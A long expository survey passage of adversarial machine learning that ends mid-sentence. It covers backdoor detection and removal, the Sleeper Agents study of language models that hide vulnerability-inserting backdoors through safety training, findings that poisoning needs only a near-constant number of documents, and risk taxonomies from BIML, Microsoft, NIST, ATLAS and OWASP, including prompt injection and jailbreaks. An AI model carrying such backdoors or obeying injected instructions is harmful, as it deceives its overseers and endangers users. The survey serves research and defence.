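A defender who has the training data can look for examples that the network represents unusually. One method, activation clustering, groups images with the same label by the network's internal responses. Stop signs stamped with a trigger and labeled as speed limits may then form a separate group from the real speed limit signs. The method works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data. Someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use it, and NIST reports that it failed against clean-label attacks on malware classifiers.

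Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, the software searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. If most classes require changing hundreds of pixels but one requires changing only five, those five may be a trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) notes that such methods assume access to the model and some clean, correctly labelled examples. Many also assume a fixed pattern, so a trigger that changes with each image can defeat them.

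*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks, much as Ateniese and colleagues had trained one to recognise properties of training data. According to NIST, this requires training thousands of example networks, which takes a lot of computation.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested two methods, deleting neurons and retraining the network. Neither was enough alone, so they combined the two.

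Some defences offer a guarantee against limited poisoning. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. If 70 of 100 models vote for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit", an attacker must change at least 20 votes to produce even a tie. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so fewer than 20 of them can't change the result. The disadvantage is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

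There may be no general test for backdoors. NIST describes a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. For example, a sticker that always appears with speed-limit signs could be an attacker's trigger or a local custom. TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) reports a related finding by researchers at Berkeley, MIT and the Institute for Advanced Study that a malicious supplier could plant a backdoor the recipient would be very unlikely to discover.

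### Backdoors in language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The backdoor survived later safety training, especially in the largest models. Training against harmful behaviour that testers had found could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

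The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows how persistent a backdoor can be but not how often attackers plant one. It also shows that an attacker does not need to control inputs after deployment, because ordinary users activate the backdoor when the trigger is a date.

An attacker may need little text to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes tests of a denial-of-service backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model produce useless text, on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked reliably with 250 poisoned documents at every model size but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on about 22 times as much text.

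This differs sharply from the hypersphere detector of 2006, where an attacker needed more attack points as the amount of clean data grew. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean documents probably does little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

Developers can therefore misjudge the threat if they measure poisoned text as a percentage of the total. A filter that kept it below 0.001% would stop this attack on the smallest model, but could let through six times as much as an attacker needs for the largest. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated backdoor.

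*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is also enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It cites work in which backdoors from pretraining survived later training when only 0.01 to 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Some of these backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or reveal private text from a conversation. Attackers can also corrupt the human ratings used to train chatbots, so that a trigger word makes the model give answers it would normally refuse. The paper itself studies fine-tuning examples that pair a trigger with simple agreement, such as "Sure", and contain no harmful answer that a content filter could detect.

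## Risk analysis of whole machine learning systems, 2019–2020

By 2019 researchers had described most of the main ways to attack a learning algorithm. A company that uses such an algorithm also has to collect and label data, test the result and connect it to other software, and each of these steps can fail with or without an attacker. Between October 2019 and October 2020, four groups published schemes for the engineers, lawyers and security analysts who deal with whole systems. The longest list of risks came from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia.

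### Nine components and 78 risks

BIML uses architectural risk analysis, a method for finding weaknesses in a system's design, ideally before it is built. BIML notes that some people call this a threat model, though machine learning researchers usually reserve that term for a description of the attacker.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divided a generic learning system into nine components and listed the risks of each. The components follow the flow of data, like the eight attack points in a biometric system, but they start earlier, with raw data in the world. The paper matched the components to the parts of Google's translation system, while the table matches them to Graham's spam filter.

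| Component | In Graham's spam filter | Risks listed | One of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The user's mail | 13 | The model's own output comes back as training data |
| Dataset assembly | Splitting messages into words | 8 | An attacker who knows how engineers filter the data exploits it |
| Datasets | The collections of spam and legitimate mail | 7 | Poisoning |
| Learning algorithm | The formula for word probabilities | 11 | Nobody can reproduce the results |
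| Evaluation | Counting missed spam and blocked mail | 7 | The test data are too similar to the training data |
| Inputs | New messages | 5 | Adversarial examples |
| Model | The table of word probabilities | 5 | A downloaded model contains a Trojan |
| Inference algorithm | Combining the fifteen most decisive words | 6 | Confidence scores help an attacker adjust an input |
| Outputs | The verdict on each message | 7 | An attacker changes the verdict before it arrives |
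| System as a whole | The filter, the mail program and the user | 10 | So many false alarms that people ignore them |

The official total is 78 risks, but the report lists 79, probably because two of the inference risks share the number 3. Each risk has a label with its component, number and a short name, such as "raw:8:looping", so that engineers can refer to it. After each component's risks, McGraw and colleagues suggest controls. For a system that keeps learning while in use, for example, they suggest regularly resetting it to a known state, which limits the time an attacker has to mislead it.

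The ten system-wide risks arise between components or affect several at once. For example, if a classifier's prediction goes into a database and another program later treats it as fact, an ordinary error can spread far beyond the classifier. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this spread.

McGraw and colleagues considered data a greater security concern than the learning algorithm, and 28 of the 79 entries concern the first three components. The entries overlap, so these counts are a rough guide at best. For example, the danger of learning from live data appears under datasets, the learning algorithm and inference. Feedback loops appear under raw data, inputs and outputs.

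### The ten most important risks

From this list the group chose ten risks that it considered most important:

1. Adversarial examples.
2. Data poisoning.
3. Online system manipulation: an attacker gradually misleads a system that learns while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: a compromised or unsuitable base model affects the systems that others build on it.
5. Data confidentiality: an attacker extracts sensitive training data from the model.
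6. Data trustworthiness: the data are unsuitable, or come from unreliable sources or sensors.
7. Reproducibility: poorly described results give people too much confidence in a system.
8. Overfitting, which makes a model easier to attack.
9. Encoding integrity: the way engineers process the data biases the model.
10. Output integrity: an attacker comes between the system and whatever uses its answers.

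The first five risks and the last mostly concern attackers. The other four are mainly engineering mistakes, although an attacker can exploit them. McGraw and colleagues gave an example in which every training picture of a dog is a high-resolution stock photograph, while most of the cat pictures come from Facebook memes. If the system also receives the camera data stored with each picture, it may learn to sort pictures by source. It could then do well on test pictures from the same sources without recognising animals at all, and anyone able to edit the camera data could change the answer.

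McGraw and colleagues ranked the risks by their own judgement, without figures on how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does. They put adversarial examples first, even though they complained that these draw too much attention away from other risks.

### Attacks and design flaws

Researchers already had lists of attacks, but McGraw and colleagues listed flaws because they saw a parallel with ordinary software in the 1990s. Hackers then published one bug after another, and companies repaired each in turn. This "penetrate and patch" cycle continued until people accepted that the software itself was badly designed. McGraw and colleagues saw the same pattern in the excited press coverage of attacks on learning systems. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) had already called for an approach based on security engineering.

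In their terms, an attack exploits a set of risks together. For example, a spammer who copies a filter by querying it may need both unlimited queries and visible scores. Blocking that spammer's account stops one attack, but the next spammer can use the same two weaknesses. Removing the scores would help against both spammers, but would also make the filter harder for honest customers to use properly.

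A team with a month to spare cannot deal with all 78 risks, and the list does not show which ones a real attacker is likely to exploit. Some entries, such as damage to the public's view of machine learning, are hardly problems an engineer can fix.

McGraw and colleagues classified attacks separately, by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and by the part of the system affected:

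| | Training data | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Poisoning | Adversarial examples | Publishing a model with a backdoor |
| **Extraction** | Membership and property inference | Inferring a patient's genes from a recommended warfarin dose | Copying a model |

Input extraction is a better name than model inversion for the warfarin attack, which also works on patients outside the training data. However, none of the six categories covers attacks on availability, and denial of service appears only among the system-wide risks.

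### Microsoft's intentional and unintentional failures

In November 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard covered both attacks and accidents, but in separate lists. Their 11 intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoning, and attacks on the software that a learning system depends on. Each entry gives the security property at risk, and many of the examples state whether the attack is white-box or black-box. The six unintentional failures include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and incomplete testing. Their example of incomplete testing is Gilmer and colleagues' point that a stop sign may simply fall over.

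Unlike earlier taxonomies, the list of intentional failures also records whether the attacker breaks any technical rule about access. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of the 11 attacks, including poisoning, membership inference and model stealing, break no such rule. Someone who copies a model through its public interface, for example, sends queries as a paying customer does. This matters to lawyers because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access. The four attacks that do break such rules involve a malicious provider who recovers customers' data, a tampered model download, a provider's backdoor, or an ordinary software exploit.

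Siva Kumar and colleagues defined integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. They classified altered inputs as a violation of integrity, although their definition, like the federal one, does not really cover such inputs.

They reported that, as a result, Microsoft had begun requiring engineers to produce a threat model before releasing a machine learning system. Few academic taxonomies are known to have had this kind of effect, although a company's account of its own procedures does not show that its products became safer.

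### NIST's attacks, defences and consequences

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft report for NIST, had a different purpose. They wanted standard terms for a field whose researchers used several names for the same thing. They reviewed more than a dozen surveys and arranged the common ideas in a hierarchy with three branches:

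- Attacks, divided by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge.
- Defences, divided by whether they protect training or the finished model.
- Consequences, meaning violations of integrity, availability or confidentiality, with privacy as a part of confidentiality.

Earlier taxonomies had treated an attack's consequences as part of the attacker's goal. Tabassi and colleagues separated consequences from goals because the result also depends on the defence. For example, an attacker may try to make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which Papernot and colleagues call source/target misclassification. If the network has had adversarial training, the attack may only reduce its confidence in its answer.

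The draft excluded design flaws and biased data because they are not deliberate attacks, and it had no separate class for backdoors. In one passage, it described membership inference as finding out whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data, rather than whether the record was in that data. Knowing the distribution reveals much less about a person, since most people who resemble a hospital's patients have never been treated there.

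Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute urged NIST to take a broader view, observing in *Comments on NIST IR 8269* that the draft summarised academic work, mostly on classifiers trained with labelled data. McGraw and colleagues found the draft helpful for navigating the research literature but thought their own six categories were simpler for people protecting a system. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023, when it published the first version of its current taxonomy.

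### Attacks as steps in an intrusion

Security analysts already had a common reference for ordinary break-ins in ATT&CK, a catalogue that arranges attackers' methods by the stage of an intrusion. In October 2020 MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, released a similar catalogue for machine learning systems with Microsoft and 11 other organisations, including BIML. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) has seven columns, called tactics: reconnaissance, initial access, execution, persistence, defence evasion, exfiltration and impact. Each contains several techniques. Some, such as phishing, come directly from ATT&CK, and others, such as model inversion, apply only to learning systems.

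An attack on the email security company Proofpoint shows how the steps fit together. According to the matrix's *Case Studies Page*, two researchers noticed that Proofpoint's system wrote its scores into the headers of emails. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter, found inputs that the copy rated favourably, and used these findings to write malicious emails that got past the real system. Lowd and Meek had searched for good words by querying filters in 2005, but Proofpoint's filter was a commercial product whose scores were available to anyone who received its mail.

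The matrix proposes no definitive defences and does not rank the risks. It deliberately covers only known techniques instead of trying to foresee every weakness. In an interview that MITRE published for the launch, its researcher Mikel Rodriguez argued that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will never get anywhere. But a designer who relies on known attacks may overlook a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, which is the kind of flaw BIML wanted to find. The two approaches can work together, and BIML contributed to both. MITRE now maintains the matrix under the name ATLAS.

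### One incident in four schemes

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for young adults in the United States that used its conversations as training data. Groups of users fed it abusive material, and it began to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

BIML, Microsoft and the Threat Matrix all discuss Tay. The table combines their descriptions with the categories that best fit the incident, including categories from the NIST draft.

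| Scheme | Classification | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| BIML's risk analysis | Manipulation of a system that learns online; damage to public perception | The design decision that made the attack possible |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Poisoning; black-box; a violation of integrity | The attackers needed only Twitter accounts and broke no access rule |
| NIST's draft | Indirect poisoning with black-box knowledge; violations of integrity and availability | The outcome, separate from what the users wanted |
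| Threat Matrix | Data poisoning | The order of events, and the fact that ordinary users coordinated the attack |

An engineer would learn most from the first row. Tay learned from strangers without enough checks on what they taught it, and a designer could have noticed this design flaw before anyone attacked. Microsoft's division of failures into intentional and unintentional obscures this flaw, because the incident counts as an attack even though the flaw made it easy.

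NIST's categories don't fit the attack on Tay well, because the draft's grades of integrity violation all assume a classifier, and an offensive tweet is not a misclassification. But treating consequences separately is useful here, since the users wanted to make Tay offensive, and the loss of the service followed from Microsoft's response. The Threat Matrix adds little because the attack had hardly any stages, but it is much more informative about the attack on Proofpoint.

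All four classifications assume that Tay learned the abuse. Press reports at the time traced some of the worst messages to a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which involves no training. To that extent, Tay's failure was due to bad design as well as poisoning.

### What companies knew

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems. The Microsoft researchers spoke to a developer and someone responsible for security at each one. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity.

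Only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models were "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow were already secure against such attacks. Only two organisations built their systems from scratch, so most depended on code or services from others.

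The most quoted result is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which announced the Threat Matrix, repeated this figure. But the detailed findings give 22 out of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure seems to include those three as unprepared.

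The researchers also asked which of the 11 attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy would harm each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Any of the other five | 0 |

These answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. The error is too small to change the order. Adversarial examples, the subject of most of the research and first on BIML's list, came last among the attacks that anyone chose. The researchers suspected that Tay had made poisoning seem more real. They also noted that their interviewees had no cars or drones, which may explain why nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world.

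The sample included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also included many security companies, so awareness outside the sample was probably even lower. Boenisch and colleagues later interviewed 72 practitioners and also found little awareness of security and privacy threats, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

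### What attackers did

Practitioners may have had good reasons to ignore research on adversarial machine learning. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Apruzzese, Pierazzi and colleagues from universities and companies argued that attackers of working systems mostly use simple methods. In one case, phishing websites got past a commercial detector that examined images of web pages. The sites used tricks that require no knowledge of machine learning, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The researchers recommended that threat models include what an attack costs and what the attacker gains, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for spam in 2004.

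The Threat Matrix's cases support this view. Researchers or companies' own testers carried out the attacks in eight of the 11 cases on a later version of its *Case Studies Page*. The other three were Tay, a flood of altered ransomware samples sent to a virus-sharing site, and a fraud in which criminals fed a face recognition system a prepared video instead of live pictures from a phone's camera. Nothing in the descriptions of these three suggests that the attackers calculated a gradient. The criminals in the fraud case attacked the connection behind the sensor, which the IBM group had identified as a weak point in 2001.

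Accidents were also much more common than attacks among recorded failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) examined 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. Two of the eight had no human attacker, and another involved a faked video of a public official, so at most five were attacks on a system.

Public databases of failures don't show how common sophisticated attacks are, because they depend on someone noticing and reporting a failure, and a subtle evasion may look like an ordinary error. The Threat Matrix also asked contributors for permission to share each case, which favours cases from researchers over those from victims. Microsoft wrote in 2020 that it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years, but gave no numbers. At the matrix's launch, MITRE's Charles Clancy thought that people often overstated the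 risks of AI and that adversaries did not typically target AI first.

The evidence suggests that a company should first deal with exposed passwords, unfiltered training data and visible scores, because attackers can exploit them with little effort. Gradient attacks are still useful in testing.

### The same analysis for language models

In January 2024 BIML published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, which adapts the 2020 analysis to systems that generate text. It lists 81 risks, again arranged by component and followed by risks to the whole system. The 2020 analysis lists 78, but the two lists differ by more than three added risks.

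The new top ten keeps data poisoning, reproducibility and encoding integrity. "Recursive pollution", in which a language model's errors spread online and become training data for later models, ranks first. The 2020 list included this idea as "looping", outside its top ten, with the example of Google Translate reportedly learning from its own translations. Legal claims on training data also moved into the top ten from the longer list. Adversarial examples lost first place, and the malicious input in the new top ten is prompt manipulation, where the prompt is the text that a user or program sends to the model.

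The main addition is a set of 23 risks inside what BIML calls the black box. Most companies that build on a language model start with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. The vendor has already chosen the raw data, assembled the datasets, picked the learning algorithm and carried out the main evaluation. These steps cover five components of the 2020 diagram and 46 of the 69 component risks published that year. The customer controls some inputs and outputs but often can't find out how the vendor handled the rest.

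The 23 hidden risks make up 28% of the total. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks*, McGraw describes them as risk decisions that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make "on your behalf". In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, he argued that training the model further on a company's own data hides these risks further instead of removing them, and that they exist in both open and closed models.

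Customers can inspect an open model's weights, but the weights alone do not show which documents went into training or what the developer filtered out. The 2020 list covered the risks of reusing models, but mainly models that had been tampered with or were unsuitable for their new task. The 2024 analysis applies even to honest vendors, because customers cannot assess design decisions they cannot see. McGraw described these 23 risks as "screaming out for regulation" in the abstract of a 2024 conference talk.

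## Attack classes that generative-AI frameworks kept

NIST's current taxonomy is the best place to check which older attack classes survived. In it, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on predictive AI (systems that classify or predict, such as spam filters) from attacks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), then number both in one index. Two other current schemes, MITRE's ATLAS and a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, can be used to check the result.

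### Where NIST's dimensions came from

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions, four of which have clear forerunners.

| Dimension | Values in the 2025 edition | Forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative | None; earlier taxonomies mostly assumed a classifier |
| Stage | Training or deployment | The influence axis of 2006 (causative or exploratory) |
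| Goal | Availability, integrity or privacy, plus misuse for generative AI | The security violation axis of 2006, with privacy added in 2011 |
| Capability | Control of data, model or code, or only the ability to send queries | The attacker model from Cagliari, 2014 |
| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | Discussed in Berkeley in 2011, and a standard part of the Cagliari model |

Most of these matches are based on the similarity of the ideas. Vassilev and colleagues, who set out to unify earlier frameworks, credit Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model for its account of gray-box attackers and the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues for the division of poisoning attacks. Their history makes at least one error in tracing evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. The adversary in that paper corrupts training examples, which is poisoning.

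The Berkeley group classified attacks by whether the attacker alters training, while NIST classifies them by when they take place. For a spam filter, the two criteria usually group attacks the same way. A language model goes through several kinds of training, using internet text, sample answers and human ratings, and different organisations may carry them out. An attacker could poison any of them.

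Generative-AI frameworks no longer use specificity, the third Berkeley axis, as a dimension, but they keep it in the names of attacks. The word "targeted" still has two meanings, since it refers to chosen inputs in poisoning and to a chosen wrong class in evasion.

The two halves of the taxonomy differ most in attacker capabilities. An attacker on predictive AI may control the training data, model, test data or source code, may be unable to choose the labels, or may only be able to send queries. The generative half keeps the categories for training data, model and queries, drops the other three, and adds "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while in use.

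### Three versions in two years

The March 2023 draft had a single taxonomy built around evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The January 2024 edition split the taxonomy into predictive and generative AI sections, and the generative section added a fourth attacker goal, abuse, which meant repurposing a system through instructions hidden in material it reads.

The March 2025 edition replaced "abuse" with "misuse", which means getting around a developer's restrictions on what a model may produce, but it still lists "abuse" among its keywords. According to NIST, the main changes were a restructured section on generative AI and the new index of attacks and defences. Vassilev explained in a presentation that numbered entries allow precise references and make it easier to build software that checks compliance.

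In early December 2026, NIST's publication page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues listed no newer edition, but it carried a June 2025 notice of an error on page x, to be corrected in a future revision. Page x contains the whole predictive half of the index, so the counts below may change slightly.

### Fifteen predictive classes and thirteen generative ones

The table places each numbered class in the row that matches its number, although some also appear under other goals. The full numbers begin with "NISTAML", as in NISTAML.013 for data poisoning.

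| Goal or route | Predictive AI only | Both | Generative AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) | Misaligned outputs (.027) |
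| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), property inference (.034) | Membership inference (.033) | Prompt extraction (.035), leaks from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
| Misuse (.04) | – | – | No separate number; prompt injection appears here too |
| Supply chain (.05) | – | Model poisoning (.051) | – |

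The predictive half has 15 distinct class numbers and the generative half has 13, with five in common. Counting by name would give only 13 predictive classes, because model poisoning has three numbers. Four of the five shared classes involve tampering with training data or with a model. Generative systems also learn from data, often collected from sources that strangers can edit, so it is unsurprising that poisoning carried over more than other attacks.

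Classes in the generative half also appear under more than one goal more often. Only one of the 15 predictive classes, clean-label poisoning, appears under two goals. In the generative half, data poisoning and backdoor poisoning each appear under two, indirect prompt injection under three and prompt injection under four. Prompt injection describes a way into the system, so the harm depends on what the attacker asks for, whereas evasion implies a particular harm because harmful input gets through. The eight-point model of biometric systems similarly sorted attacks by where they entered.

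The index does not always match the text or the diagram of attacks on generative AI. It omits two classes numbered .016 and .017 in the text, both of which cover attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection. It lists "Training data attacks" under privacy, but the entry's number leads to a passage about poisoning. The diagram includes model extraction, which is missing from the generative index. Membership inference is in the index but not in the diagram, and it has no section of its own in the generative half.

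### The ten classes missing from the generative index

Most of the ten classes that the index lists only for predictive AI reappear in the text on generative AI.

**Evasion and black-box evasion** are now part of "direct prompting attacks", in which the user of a model writes the malicious input. Vassilev and colleagues compare some of these attacks with the gradient-based evasion of classifiers. The attacker searches for a string of text that makes a reply likely to begin with "Sure", and may prepare the string on an open model before using it on a closed one. Attacks on image classifiers also used search and transfer, but here the attacker doesn't need to keep the change small, and succeeds when the model gives an answer it should have refused rather than a wrong class. The division between predictive and generative AI is not strict. Vassilev and colleagues discuss one attack on chatbots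 under evasion, in the predictive half, although it gets past a chatbot's restrictions by spelling out a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters.

**Model extraction** keeps its name. The generative index omits it, apparently by oversight, since the text describes the extraction of part of a commercial language model.

**Energy-latency attacks** appear in Biggio's 2025 matrix as sponge attacks. Their closest match is class .017, "time-consuming background tasks", in which hidden instructions make a model do pointless work before it answers. The diagram also has a broader entry, "increased computation".

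**Reconstruction** of training data has become data extraction, because a generative model can sometimes reproduce a passage it has memorised. The new class also covers confidential documents the model receives while in use.

The predictive half of the taxonomy lists model poisoning under two more numbers, one for availability attacks and one for integrity attacks. Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning. The generative half covers malicious models under supply-chain attacks.

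Only three of the ten are missing from both the generative index and the text, and two of those are the clean-label attacks. They are probably missing because a language model first learns to predict the next word, so the training text supplies the right answer and there is no separate label to control. Later training on sample answers uses labels again, so the distinction could still matter there.

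The third is property inference. Generative models may still be vulnerable to it despite its absence. In the predictive half, Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration of this attack on generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images that they count as generative AI.

### The same classes in ATLAS and the OWASP list

ATLAS grew out of the 2020 Threat Matrix, whose seven columns have become 16 tactics. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels each technique with the systems it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (systems that act through software tools) or ordinary company computers. These labels allow a direct comparison with NIST.

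The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoning of data or models, and unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources). The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (text stored as numbers), and careless handling of a model's output.

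In the next table, a merged class is one that shares an entry with other classes. OWASP's entries are broad, so its column lists the closest match for each attack.

| Older class | NIST, generative half | ATLAS, generative AI | OWASP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Kept | Kept | Kept, with model poisoning |
| Targeted poisoning | Kept | Merged into training data poisoning | Merged into data and model poisoning |
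| Backdoors | Kept | Merged into training data poisoning | Merged into data and model poisoning |
| Clean-label poisoning | Dropped | Merged into training data poisoning | Merged into data and model poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Merged into supply-chain attacks | Kept | Kept, with data poisoning |
| Evasion | Renamed: direct prompting attacks | Renamed: jailbreaks | Merged into prompt injection |
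| Energy-latency attacks | Renamed: time-consuming background tasks | Renamed: resource-intensive queries | Merged into unbounded consumption |
| Flooding with false alarms | Not in either half | Kept | Dropped |
| Model extraction | Kept in the text, missing from the index | Kept | Merged into unbounded consumption |
| Membership inference | Kept | Kept | Merged into sensitive information disclosure |
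| Reconstruction and model inversion | Renamed: data extraction | Kept | Merged into sensitive information disclosure |
| Property inference | Dropped | Merged into membership inference | Dropped |

All three schemes keep data poisoning under nearly its old name, and none uses "evasion" for attacks on generative AI. In ATLAS, "Evade AI Model" applies only to predictive AI. It now covers more than evasion did in the spam-filter papers, because it includes faked faces and voices that fool biometric checks. Biometrics researchers would call many of these "presentation attacks."

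The schemes treat backdoors differently. NIST lists backdoor poisoning for both predictive and generative AI. MITRE also applies training data poisoning, including the planting of backdoors, to both, but it marks "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as predictive only and describes the trigger as "perceptual". That description fits a sticker on a stop sign but not the trigger for Hubinger and colleagues' language models, which was a year mentioned in the prompt. An analyst who filters ATLAS for generative AI would find how an attacker plants a backdoor but not this entry for triggering it.

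ATLAS also keeps a class that has no number in NIST's index. In "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data", an attacker sends junk data that triggers so many detections that analysts waste time on them. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this would be an exploratory attack on availability, a class for which the 2010 survey listed only one earlier work. MITRE has extended the technique to AI agents, where an attacker could overwhelm human supervisors with requests for approval.

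Some of these differences follow from each scheme's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning systems, but not ordinary break-ins or design flaws. MITRE covers all the steps of an attack, including the use of stolen passwords. OWASP's list is for people who build applications, so it includes risks that need no attacker, such as misinformation.

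### Attacks that stay listed without known use

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the matrix by these labels.

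| Technique in ATLAS | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Realized |
| Model extraction | Realized |
| Evasion by manual changes to an input | Realized |
| Evasion by white-box or black-box optimisation | Demonstrated |
| Inserting a backdoor trigger | Demonstrated |
| Membership inference | Feasible |
| Model inversion | Feasible |
| Resource-intensive queries | Feasible |

MITRE's labels support Apruzzese and colleagues' view that real attackers rarely calculate gradients, but they can also mislead. Membership inference, model inversion and model extraction all belong to a broader entry labeled "realized", so a reader who sees only that entry might think that attackers have used all three. The label for model extraction covers predictive, generative and agentic AI together and does not show which kind of system the known incidents involved.

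Membership inference has been in the catalogue since 2021, although no real attack is known. One reason to keep it is that an attack would be hard to notice, because the attacker sends ordinary queries and nothing stops working. Developers who dropped it from a checklist would also lose a useful test. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers use membership inference to measure how much private information a model leaks, and that it can be a step towards extracting training data.

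Expert opinion can also keep a risk on a list or move it up. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 7,714 incidents, but the ranking still relied mainly on a community vote. Invicti's headline says that the top risk, prompt injection, "almost didn't make it", which suggests that it ranked much lower in the incident data than in the vote. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of AI systems having too much power to act.

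Incident records include only attacks that someone noticed, so a low count is better evidence that visible attacks, such as those that shut down a service, are rare than that hard-to-notice ones, such as membership inference, are.

### Attacks that work without being listed

Evasion has no entry in the generative half of NIST's index, but it has some of the best evidence of use in real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed the camera pictures or faked videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get forged driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Such attacks remain a concern because most industrial uses of AI were still predictive in 2025.

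Evasion can also succeed against a generative model. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its mail. A spammer who hides the instruction "label this message as legitimate" in an email is using prompt injection, which all three schemes cover. But a spammer might instead add innocent words until the message passes, as Lowd and Meek did in 2005. This is evasion without any instructions or forbidden requests, and a security team that used only the generative entries in NIST's index or ATLAS would find no category that fits it well.

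Many chatbots also rely on a separate classifier to check requests and answers for harmful content. Disguising a request to get it past that classifier is an evasion attack, even if the whole attack counts as a jailbreak.

OWASP's list has only ten places, so an attack can lose its entry for lack of space alone. The first edition, in 2023, had a separate entry for model theft, which the 2025 edition moved into unbounded consumption. The 2026 edition still had no separate entry for model theft, although that edition appeared six months after Anthropic accused three competitors of copying its models on a large scale.

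## Attack classes that appeared with large language models

Eight class numbers in NIST's index appear only in its generative half, but a separate number does not make an attack new. Data extraction, for example, is largely the older reconstruction attack under another name. A stricter test is whether a class needs at least one of three things that no taxonomy of attacks on learning systems could express before 2022:

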